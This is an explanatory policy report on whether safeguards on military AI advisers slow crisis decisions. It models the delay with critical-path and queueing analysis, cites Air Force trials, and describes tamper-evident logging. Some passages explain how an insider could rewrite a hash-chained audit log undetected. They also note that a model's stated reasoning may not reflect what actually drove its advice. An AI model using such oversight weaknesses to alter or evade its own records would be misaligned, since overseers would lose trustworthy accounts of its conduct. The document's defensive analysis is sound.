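# Which safeguards on AI advice slow crisis decisions, and which cost little time

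## The speed objection and the safeguards it is aimed at

An AI adviser is an AI system that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. Armed forces usually call it a decision-support system. Many newer advisers run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary prose. Governments have started to use AI advisers to summarise intelligence, propose options and advise leaders, and some of that advice will come in crises, when a mistake can help to start a war. A safeguard is any rule, procedure or technical feature meant to reduce harm from wrong or misused AI advice. The speed objection, a common argument against safeguards, is that they slow decisions and that a state that slows its own decisions will lose to a faster rival.

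### What an AI adviser does in a crisis

The US military is building such systems. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the current administration calls the Department of Defense, announced seven "pace-setting projects" in AI. One project, Agent Network, covers AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for "decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Under another project, GenAI.mil, the department is giving leading American models to its three million soldiers and civilian staff, at every level of classification. So planners, targeting staff and people who brief ministers may use AI advisers.

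In a hypothetical crisis, a patrol ship radios shortly after two in the morning that a rival's coastguard cutter has rammed a supply boat near a disputed reef. Ten minutes later there are eleven reports from the ship, an aircraft, two embassies and social media accounts, and several are in a language the duty officer cannot read. The AI adviser translates all eleven and condenses them to one page, where it flags that two reports conflict on which vessel turned first. It also lists four responses, from a protest note to sending a destroyer, with the rival's likely reaction to each, and recommends the destroyer. The duty officer reads the page and takes it to the minister, who decides.

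The system has shaped the decision without firing a weapon or giving an order, because the minister is choosing from options it drew up from a summary it also wrote. If it mistranslated one verb in one of the reports, all four options may rest on the mistake, and the page will look just as tidy.

An autonomous weapon acts without the minister. A Senate bill on GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, defines it as a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The difference between an adviser and an autonomous weapon is sometimes unclear. A system that proposes a target every few seconds to an officer who approves nearly all of them is formally an adviser, but in practice it may come close to choosing the targets itself. In the reef case the difference is clear, because a person has time to read the advice, doubt it and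 refuse it. The dispute over safeguards is largely about how much of that time a government can spare.

### The argument from speed

The January memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, states the objection bluntly. He writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He wants the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates "as decisive variables", and to accept that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not define alignment, but in AI research the word means how well a system's behavior matches what its makers or users want. If he means it in that sense, he prefers a system that sometimes does the wrong thing today to a better one that arrives late. He also asks officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war", and he counts testing and certification among the "blockers"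 to faster fielding.

Turned into an argument about AI advice, the objection runs like this:

1. Safeguards on AI advice add delay.
2. Delay loses advantage to a faster rival.
3. The lost advantage outweighs the errors that the safeguards would have prevented.
4. So governments should refuse safeguards, or remove the ones they have.

Hegseth does not set this objection out in steps, and many people who share his worry would want a milder conclusion. The worry is reasonable. If the rival's second cutter will reach the damaged supply boat in forty minutes and the minister's answer takes fifty, the quality of the answer hardly matters. The decision window is the time between first notice of an event and the last moment when a decision can still matter. Some windows are so short that a few minutes of checking would use them up.

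The memorandum gives least support for the step from lost advantage to "outweighs". Hegseth asserts the comparison without estimating either side. Congress has treated the same comparison as unsettled. Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which is already law, requires the department to draw up security standards for the AI systems it buys, and to weigh the cost of "slowing down" AI development and deployment against the benefit of lower security risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, compare that duty with the "speed wins" passage and expect the department to favor speed. They may well be right, since the memorandum already states a result for the comparison the statute requires.

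"Delay" can also mean two different things here. Hegseth's measures are mostly about fielding speed, which is how fast a new AI system gets into use. He asks for figures on adoption and "deployment velocity". The reef case is about decision tempo, which is how quickly a government gets from new information to an executed decision, and how many such decisions it can take in a given period. A country could be quick at one and slow at the other. Evidence that a safeguard holds up the purchase of a new model therefore doesn't show that it would delay the minister's decision in the reef case. It might, if the old model is much slower or much worse than the new one, but that needs a separate argument.

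A safeguard that does slow decisions can be kept, with a waiver for urgent cases, instead of removed. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomous weapons, normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before deployment, but it lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review in case of "urgent military need". As Basumallik and colleagues explain, the fiscal 2026 act also requires the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. It is less clear whether this approach would work for AI advice in a crisis, because the crisis can be over long before Congress is notified, and officials under pressure may come to see every case as urgent.

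### Six controls

The word "safeguard" covers measures that have little in common beyond their purpose. Six of them matter for the argument.

- Logging keeps an automatic record of what the adviser received, what it produced and what its users did next. At the reef, the log would hold the eleven reports, the one-page summary and the time at which the minister opened it.
- Provenance marking attaches labels or digital signatures that show where a piece of information came from and whether AI produced or altered it. The minister could then see that the sentence about who turned first is the model's translation and that nobody in the aircraft wrote it.
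- Human sign-off is a rule that a named person must approve an AI recommendation before anyone acts on it. The duty officer might have to approve the page before it goes up, or the minister the order before it goes out.
- An independent analysis channel supplies a second assessment of the same question from people, sensors or models that do not depend on the first. A linguist working from the original recordings would qualify, while a second copy of the same model reading the first copy's summary would not.
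- A launch ban forbids any AI system to take the decision to fire a nuclear weapon. It can leave AI free to do other work in the nuclear forces, such as sorting the data from warning sensors.
- Testing before use means running the adviser on realistic cases, hostile ones included, before a government relies on it. A tester might feed it a hundred past incidents at sea and count how often it gets the facts wrong.

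Members of Congress have backed several of these safeguards for some time. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces the launch ban to a bipartisan 2023 effort by Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck. More bills followed around June 2026, nearly all from Democrats. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed barring AI from nuclear targeting, which goes further than a ban on launch decisions. Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced a general framework for autonomous weapons and military AI on 8 June. Senator Mark Kelly wrote another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each proposed their own.

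In October 2026, the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to write "robust guardrails" into that year's defense bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the Senate's moves but found important gaps in what those moves would do for civilians.

The law already requires some testing. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the department to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to finish assessing its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, will have fewer users than that. An AI adviser that serves one commander and a small crisis staff could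 fall below the threshold.

Independent channels have the longest history of the six safeguards, and that history is unrelated to language models. In missile warning, the United States looks for confirmation of an attack from two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radar, a practice called dual phenomenology. The proposal for AI advice applies the same idea to a new source of error.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

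These proposals could become binding through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises US military spending and sets policy for the department. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers try to attach proposals that would never get their own vote. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft for fiscal 2027 on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the sections on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow the Reed–Coons bill and include substantial portions of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the base text. This is some evidence that the controls have support beyond the minority party.

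| What the committee's text would require | Nearest of the six controls |
|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment", and systems that human operators can supervise | Human sign-off, loosely |
| Means to intervene in a system or terminate its operation, and a fail-safe for manual control | None: a brake on a system already running |
| Records of target-selection data and logic | Logging |
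| A repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Logging, pooled across the department |
| Criteria for verification, validation, testing and evaluation | Testing before use |
| No use of AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Launch ban |

Human judgment does not necessarily require human sign-off. The phrase "human judgment" comes from Directive 3000.09, which has never clearly defined it, according to the Arms Control Association. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues cite, reads it as requiring broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but not manual control. On that reading, a commander who studies the situation and then switches a system on has exercised judgment. Sign-off goes further by requiring a person to approve each recommendation, which would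 presumably take more time.

The Arms Control Association's account of the package does not mention two of the six controls, provenance marking and independent analysis channels. It is also unclear how far the package covers an adviser like the one at the reef. Records of target selection make more sense for a system that picks targets than for one that summarises embassy cables. Some Senate drafting is broader. One bill on GovInfo sets requirements for "any autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, acquires or operates, which would cover an adviser of any kind.

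The same committee also wants speed. It wants the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, according to the Arms Control Association, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the bill orders the department to prepare for the use of AI agents across its operations "at scale and speed". The senators may have concluded that controls and speed are compatible, or the bill may contain both aims because it had so many contributors. The committee would also make the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for checking that these systems work against an adaptive enemy, even though the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

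A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee includes a section titled "Artificial Intelligence Model Rapid Deployment Framework" and another that updates policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems. The full House passed its version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

The Senate had more trouble. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to move towards debate on the committee's bill failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, when it needed sixty in favour, and that later that month senators made further motions to take up the bill. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft, which suggests that the full Senate had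 not yet passed its own version.

By early December negotiators were close to a joint text. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that it could be released within days. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman had endorsed tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. According to Faisal, those measures needed only his approval. Both reports focus on export controls, and neither mentions human judgment, target-selection records, the incident repository or the launch prohibition. Until the joint text is released, any of these provisions could be kept or dropped, so it would be a mistake to cite them as law or assume they have failed.

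The chip measures also bear on the speed objection, because a country's lead over a rival depends on the rival's pace as well as its own. One of the bills would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. A legislator could consistently vote to slow China down and to keep some checks at home.

The claim that safeguards add delay in a crisis sounds more like common sense than the rest of the argument. It justifies removing every safeguard only if each one adds delay. A signature that the minister has to wait for seems likely to add more delay than a log that a computer writes while the minister is reading. Do all six controls slow a decision, or only a few of them?

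## How to measure the time a safeguard costs

The delay a safeguard causes is the difference between when a decision takes effect with the safeguard and when it would have taken effect without it, other things equal. This delay depends on what else is going on while the safeguard runs, and it can be much shorter than the time the safeguard itself takes. A linguist who spends twelve minutes checking the translations at the reef could delay the minister by twelve minutes, by two, or not at all.

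### Preparation, latency and throughput

Some controls take up time long before a crisis begins. Testing the adviser on a hundred past incidents at sea, for example, might keep a test team busy for three weeks. This preparation time may delay the fielding of a better adviser, but it doesn't delay the minister's answer during a crisis, so it shouldn't count against the forty minutes the minister has.

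During a crisis, latency is the time one decision takes, and throughput is the number of decisions a government handles per hour. Both can be high at the same time. For example, a car factory may take two days to build each car but still finish one every minute.

A safeguard can worsen either latency or throughput without affecting the other. Suppose one officer has to read and sign every recommendation, which takes five minutes each. If there is only one recommendation that night, latency rises by five minutes and throughput hardly matters. If the staff produces twenty an hour, the officer can sign only twelve, leaving eight unsigned when the next twenty start to arrive. A second officer would double the number signed per hour, but each recommendation would still take five minutes to review.

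### The critical path

Some steps in a decision cannot start until others have finished. At the reef, the duty officer might need five minutes to read the AI adviser's page and fifteen more to get the minister onto a secure line. The minister then thinks for ten minutes and gives the order, thirty minutes after the page is ready. These steps form the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. An extra minute on any of them delays the decision by a minute.

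The linguist is not on that chain. She can start on the recordings as soon as the page is ready, and the minister needs her answer only when the thinking starts, twenty minutes later. Those twenty minutes are slack, the time by which a step off the critical path can run late without delaying the decision. Let t be the time a check takes, and let s be the slack at the point where it goes in, counted from the earliest moment the check can start to the latest moment its result can arrive without holding anything up. Then:

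delay to the decision = max(0, t − s)

The expression means "whichever is larger, zero or t − s". A twelve-minute check with twenty minutes of slack causes no delay and leaves eight minutes to spare. If the recordings are bad and the check takes twenty-six minutes, the decision comes six minutes late. If nobody calls the linguist until the minister is already on the line waiting, the slack is zero and the twelve-minute check delays the decision by twelve minutes. So a government can substantially change the delay from a check just by changing when the check starts.

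The rule is simple, but it is easy to misapply in ways that make safeguards look cheaper than they are.

- Checks can use up the same slack. If the linguist also has to spend twelve minutes on the aircraft's video, her two jobs take twenty-four minutes and the decision slips by four, although either job alone would have been free. An official who approves safeguards one at a time, and correctly finds that each costs nothing, can still end up with a package that causes delay.
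- A check runs alongside other work only if someone is free to do it. If the duty officer is the only person awake who reads the language, the check has to wait until the phone call is over, or the call has to wait for the check.
- Average durations mislead. If a check always takes twenty minutes and the slack is twenty, there is no delay. If it takes ten minutes half the time and thirty the other half, the average is still twenty, but the average delay is five minutes, because finishing early earns nothing and finishing late costs ten.
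- A check that finds a mistake creates more work. If correcting the summary takes ten minutes, the twelve-minute check becomes a twenty-two-minute one, and the minister waits for two. Whether those two minutes are a cost at all is a separate matter, since the alternative was a decision based on the mistake.

### One reviewer and a queue

The critical path describes one decision at a time. When cases keep coming and one person must review each one, most of the delay may come from waiting for that person.

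In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, cases reach a single reviewer at random, at an average rate of λ an hour, and the reviewer can finish an average of μ an hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ, a case spends an average of 1/(μ − λ) hours waiting and being reviewed. A reviewer who needs five minutes per case has μ = 12.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the hour the reviewer is busy | Mean time per case | Part of that spent waiting |
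|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | about 7 minutes | about 2 minutes |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 12 or more | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The review takes five minutes in every row. At ten cases an hour, the reviewer is idle for ten minutes of each hour, yet the average case takes half an hour because random arrivals bunch together. Nothing may come in for a quarter of an hour, then four reports arrive at once, and the reviewer could not have used the quiet time to work on them. At eleven cases an hour, the average doubles to sixty minutes.

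The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, that the reviewer takes cases in the order they come, and that the pace holds long enough for averages to settle. Any of these assumptions may fail in a crisis. If cases came exactly six minutes apart and each took exactly five minutes, nobody would wait. Fifteen cases an hour for two hours would leave a backlog of about six, which the reviewer could clear in half an hour if no more arrived. The queue never clears only if twelve or more an hour keep coming. A reviewer can also take the urgent case first, so the destroyer need not wait behind a routine cable even when the average wait is very long.

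Saying that sign-off takes five minutes doesn't fully describe the delay it causes. That figure could be right for a minister who faces one large decision and badly wrong for a targeting cell that faces many.

### What the Air Force measured

These rules need real durations, and the US Air Force has published some for military planning. In 2025 it ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), based on an Air Force model that splits command and control into 52 decisions. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025), thirteen of these belong to battle management, the running of an operation while it is under way, and each feeds into the next. One is whether an object should become a target, the next is which weapon suits it, and the one after that is what supporting moves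 the attack needs. Each sprint tested software on a small part of this sequence.

In the first sprint of an Air Force experiment, in April 2025, American and Canadian staff worked through a combat scenario in the usual way and then a similar one with AI tools. They decided about seven times faster with the tools and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the run without AI came first.

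DASH-2 followed over two weeks in July 2025 in Las Vegas. Six companies and one Air Force team wrote software for matching weapons to targets. The developers watched battle managers do the job without software, built their tools, tested them with similar crews and revised them. The Air Force then compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the software. The most quoted figures come from Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the group that leads the sprints. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds.

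Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold difference. But in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs that group, said recommendations were "sixteen-fold faster", and an airman who took part put the unaided process at about ten minutes. The two officers may have had different tools in mind, or different parts of the work. The counts of options vary just as much. Claude's ten plans against three is roughly a threefold increase, while Ohlund reported a thirtyfold one. He said that two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem, which is far more than any battle manager could read.

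The official accounts also differ on how good the machine's plans were. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) describes the software as about as accurate as humans. It adds that one algorithm produced valid recommendations 70 per cent of the time and would have passed 90 per cent with one adjustment. Claude, however, told The War Zone that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future. His example was a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud, where the sensor would not work well.

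Both descriptions can be true if people also plan poorly under pressure, and the third sprint, DASH-3, suggests that they can. In September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to produce complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. The Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), reports that people took around 19 minutes and that only 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool reached 97 per cent. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (outputs the software had made up).

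The 97 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks. It is the best tool's score, compared with the performance of people in general, and Henley gives no score for the other tools. Ohlund himself added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and chosen problems outside their normal training. The crews worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. People and software got the same twenty or so pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted all the prose before the start. The comparison of 19 minutes with one leaves out the time this preparation took.

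Claude complained that the DASH-2 software had overlooked cloud. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so people entered effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The high score therefore does not show that the developers had fixed this fault.

Even so, the speed advantage in producing options is too large for these doubts to remove. They matter more for the time a person then needs to sort good plans from bad. If an officer spent thirty seconds on each of Claude's ten plans, the step would take a little over five minutes instead of eight seconds. That is still three times faster than the staff, down from 120 times faster without the officer's review.

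### The steps that faster planning leaves alone

Writing plans is only one part of a decision. Breaking Defense notes that generating courses of action is one of thirteen steps in the Air Force's sequence for building an executable plan. That sequence covers battle management, where a crew already has its orders, whereas a minister or president has to decide whether to act at all.

If staff take 16 minutes to prepare options and leaders then talk for 20, the decision takes 36 minutes without AI. (The 20 minutes are illustrative and do not come from any of the sprints.) If AI prepares the options in eight seconds, the decision takes 20 minutes and eight seconds. Planning is 120 times faster, but the whole decision is only 1.8 times faster. Computer engineers call this effect Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part used to take. Even instant planning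 would save only another eight seconds.

A two-minute check on the critical path takes up about 6 per cent of the old total and 10 per cent of the new one. The check still takes two minutes, but its share of the decision time grows as the work around it gets faster, which may be part of why the speed objection has become more popular along with the software. A government that uses the AI and keeps the check decides in just over 22 minutes, almost 14 minutes sooner than it could before but two minutes later than a rival with the same software and no check. People who make the speed objection care about the comparison with the rival, and they are right that deciding faster than before is little comfort if the rival moves first.

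Faster planning also removes slack. When staff spent 16 minutes on options, someone could spend ten minutes verifying the underlying reports at the same time without delaying the decision. When the options arrive in eight seconds, the same check delays the leaders by nearly ten minutes if they wait for its result before they start talking. If they only need the result before they decide, the check can run during their 20 minutes of discussion and again adds no delay. However, people who have argued for a quarter of an hour from a false report may not fully drop it when the correction comes in.

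The effect on a queue can be worse. In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH linked tools for three successive decisions into one workflow. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says in Henley's official account, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six in that time with the software. He was comparing one week with the next, so his team had also had practice. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was continuing.

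If we treat Sochia's figures as rough arrival rates, two teams without the software together send a reviewer about two cases an hour. At five minutes a review, the average case clears in six minutes, including any wait. If both teams have the software and send five cases each an hour, the average rises to 30 minutes. At six each, the queue never stabilizes. The same rule, with the same reviewer, now causes a blockage instead of a small delay. A second reviewer sharing the queue would mostly fix this, bringing the average down to between six and seven minutes at either rate, but the government would have to find another trained officer before the crisis.

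The Air Force seems to be looking beyond speed. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, by Henley, describes a July 2026 sprint but gives no figures for speed or validity. In it, Ohlund says that the aim is more than faster reaction and that future experiments will give crews ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Judgment presumably takes up a larger share of the time on such problems.

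### Minutes against the decision window

Two minutes may be trivial or fatal. It depends on the decision window, and windows differ by a factor of thousands.

The shortest well-studied decision window for a political leader comes from launch under attack, the option of firing land-based nuclear missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the warheads land. Missiles from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Detection, assessment, the emergency conference, the president's decision and the launch must all happen within that time.

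Estimates of the last part, the launch sequence, vary. An article in War on the Rocks, a defense and strategy website, puts it at five minutes or more, which leaves at most 25 minutes for everything earlier. A 1975 report from RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, counted about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles were at high altitude, according to the National Security Archive's (2019) collection of declassified documents. The RAND figure leaves 23 minutes if the attack comes from Russia, and only about eight if it comes from nearby submarines.

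Most of the remaining time is spent finding out whether the attack is real. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts' estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best. A two-minute check that the president has to wait for would take a fifth of ten minutes, but most or all of Lewis's two or three. A check that runs while radar crews are still confirming the tracks might take none of the president's time under either estimate.

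| Decision | Time available | Share taken by a two-minute check on the critical path |
|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence crew (hypothetical) | about 90 seconds | more than all of it |
| President, launch under attack, on the estimate from Lewis | 2 to 3 minutes | two-thirds to all |
| President, launch under attack, on the estimate from the Congressional Research Service | under 10 minutes | at least a fifth |
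| Minister at the reef (hypothetical) | 40 minutes | 5% |
| President Kennedy, from learning of the missiles in Cuba to announcing a naval quarantine, October 1962 | 6 days | about 0.02% |

Whether a safeguard takes too long depends on which option it would delay, because each option has its own deadline. A president who lets the 30 minutes run out loses the chance to fire the land-based missiles before the warheads arrive, but can still retaliate, because missiles on submarines might survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. The Congressional Research Service points out that a president may choose to delay for this reason. Some analysts would give up the prompt option altogether, since a leader who cannot launch in haste has time to find out whether the warning was false, as several were during the Cold War. In their view, a check that uses up the launch window sacrifices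 little of value. Others think that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence.

Other crises last for days or weeks. Kennedy learned about the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962. He announced the quarantine on 22 October, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October. A blockade of Taiwan could easily last longer. In crises like these, an hour's check on the main decisions would cause little noticeable delay.

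But a long crisis also includes decisions that must be made quickly. A government may take a week to decide on a blockade, and the captain who meets the first ship that refuses to stop may then have ten minutes to respond. Over several weeks there would be hundreds of such encounters, each with reports to verify and permissions to request, and keeping up with the number of encounters could become a worse problem than the delay in each one. It therefore makes more sense to measure the time available for each decision than to sort whole crises into fast and slow.

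### When the AI adviser itself takes time

The calculations so far have kept human deliberation fixed at 20 minutes, assuming that AI could only shorten the staff work before it. That may overstate the time AI saves. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) reports on an exercise about a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan, held at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Experts on technology and on the region worked through the crisis, and one of the paper's conclusions was that AI could slow the decision down.

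The clearest example came when the experts considered an imaginary AI assistant that would propose military options and explain the likely consequences. Before turning to the options, they wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. They had one more source of advice and, as with the others, had to decide whether to trust it. AI tools that sort existing material also produce new material, which officials would have to weigh and authenticate.

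Other delays came from AI that the experts weren't using themselves. The exercise included a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, and even then the public might already be demanding action that they could not ignore. The experts also struggled to interpret China's moves after receiving intelligence that an AI system was making some of China's decisions, because an aggressive step could be a deliberate choice or a malfunction.

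A game at George Mason University in December 2023 offers similar but less direct evidence. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a human team and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, each played a committee of senior American officials in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The human team concentrated on the few issues it thought most pressing. GPT-4 gave a long list of recommendations every turn, covering almost every angle, but left some direct questions unanswered. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered many of its extra ideas, such as evacuation plans, and often adopted them. This suggests the advice was useful, but a longer list also gives a committee more to discuss, and it has to ask again when a question goes unanswered.

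Neither exercise measured time. The Carnegie group discussed an assistant that did not exist and had no comparison group working without one. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, which would probably leave fewer questions unanswered. The exercises do offer a plausible reason why deliberation could take longer. The DASH figures don't contradict it, because the sprints timed how long it took to produce options, and no cabinet had to agree on one.

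In the earlier illustration, AI saved 15 minutes and 52 seconds of planning. If the leaders spend more than that asking where the AI adviser's options came from and whether to believe them, they finish later than they would have without the adviser. A safeguard that helps them settle those questions quickly could then save more time than it takes. For example, a label showing which sentences the model translated and which came from the aircraft's crew might take ten seconds to read and spare the minister a five-minute phone call.

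Chivvis and Kavanagh think that prior experience and training could decide whether AI helps or hurts in a crisis meeting. People who have used a system know where it tends to fail and can rely on it faster when time is short. If that is right, a government can move some of the delay out of the crisis by having its ministers ask their questions about the AI adviser months earlier.

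## Logging and provenance marking

When the minister at the reef asks where an option came from, a log or a label can shorten the search. Both safeguards take more time than people often assume. A computer does the recording and labelling in thousandths of a second, but people spend time reading labels, arguing over missing ones and working around a log they don't trust.

### What a log of AI advice should hold

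A month after the reef decision, an investigator could use six items to trace the minister's order back to the eleven reports.

| Item | What the log would hold at the reef |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The duty officer's request, word for word, and any standing instructions that the software added |
| Model version | The exact model and settings, since an update can change the answer to the same request |
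| Sources retrieved | The eleven reports with their arrival times, and anything else the adviser looked up |
| Output | The summary and the four options, as the adviser first produced them |
| Human edits | The duty officer's deletion of "possibly" from the line about which vessel turned first |
| Decision | What the minister ordered, when, and whether the minister had opened the page |

Most of the recent logging designs are for AI agents and need some adapting for AI advisers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each action eight fields, which include the proposed action, its results, its sources, the software versions in use, the rules that other software applied, the person who approved the action and any other agent that requested it. It has no dedicated field for a person's edits to a text. Those edits matter more with an adviser, because a duty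 officer who cuts "possibly" from the advice can give the minister a false certainty that the model didn't cause.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a design closer to what an adviser needs. Its log has six types of entry: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation (a person's review of an earlier entry). Each entry links to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion and follow the links back. In Nakrani's tests, the longest such search, through 100,000 linked entries, took about 110 milliseconds. With a decent interface, a log like this could help answer the minister's question during the call.

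A log without that structure is much less useful in a hurry. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a simulated agent's records and searched for the safety check that should have caught it. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. An officer who spent thirty seconds on each of the 78 false leads would lose 39 minutes, nearly all the time available at the reef.

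Designers disagree about whether logs should include the model's reasoning, the working notes that many language models write before they answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because the notes vary between providers and contracts may forbid storing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. The case for keeping it seems stronger for a model that gives advice, because an investigator will want to know why the model recommended sending a destroyer rather than a protest note. However, the written reasoning may not be what produced the recommendation.

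American rules on logging AI are general. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Its *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires them to make their AI auditable and to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable, but it does not list what a log must contain. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill that the intelligence committee sent to the full chamber in May, would have ODNI consider rules for logging the actions of AI agents and the inputs behind them. But the bill's definition of an agent excludes any system that only gives a person information or advice, so the adviser at the reef could fall outside this bill as well as the defense bill's rule on target-selection records.

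### Writing the log in the background

A program can keep the log without making the duty officer wait:

1. The duty officer submits a request. The software puts a copy in a queue and passes the request to the model straight away.
2. As the adviser works, the software adds each source, draft and answer to the queue.
3. A background process takes the entries in order and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one letter of the data gives a different fingerprint.
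4. The process stores each entry together with the hash of the entry before it.
5. Every few minutes it sends the latest hash to another organisation for safekeeping.

Linking the entries like this makes a hash chain. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

If someone later rewrites entry 7, the disputed translation, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. Correcting entry 8 creates the same mismatch with entry 9, and so on to the end of the log. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, built a checker that recomputes the chain from a fixed starting value and reports where the first mismatch is. Nakrani altered, reordered, deleted or inserted entries in 2,000 trials, and the check detected the change every time. Checking 100,000 entries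 took 1.2 seconds.

The chain alone does not stop an insider who controls the storage. At the recording speed Nakrani measured, that person could rewrite all 100,000 entries in about four seconds and leave a chain that passes every check. The outside copy in step 5 guards against this because the rewritten chain would no longer match it. Bindschaedler and colleagues also found that a plain chain missed changes to the last entry, since no later entry could expose them. Sealing every hundred entries under a joint hash fixed this problem.

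A hash cannot reveal a conversation that was never logged. If the duty officer phones a colleague to ask what the adviser "really" meant, the log will be intact but will not include the call.

### When the log holds up the answer

If the system writes the log in the background, the computer may crash after showing the page but before saving the record, and the minister may act on advice that has left no trace. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that any system must either answer before the record is safe and risk losing it, or wait until the record is on disk. Beshane's program offers both options and issues a signed receipt showing which one the user got.

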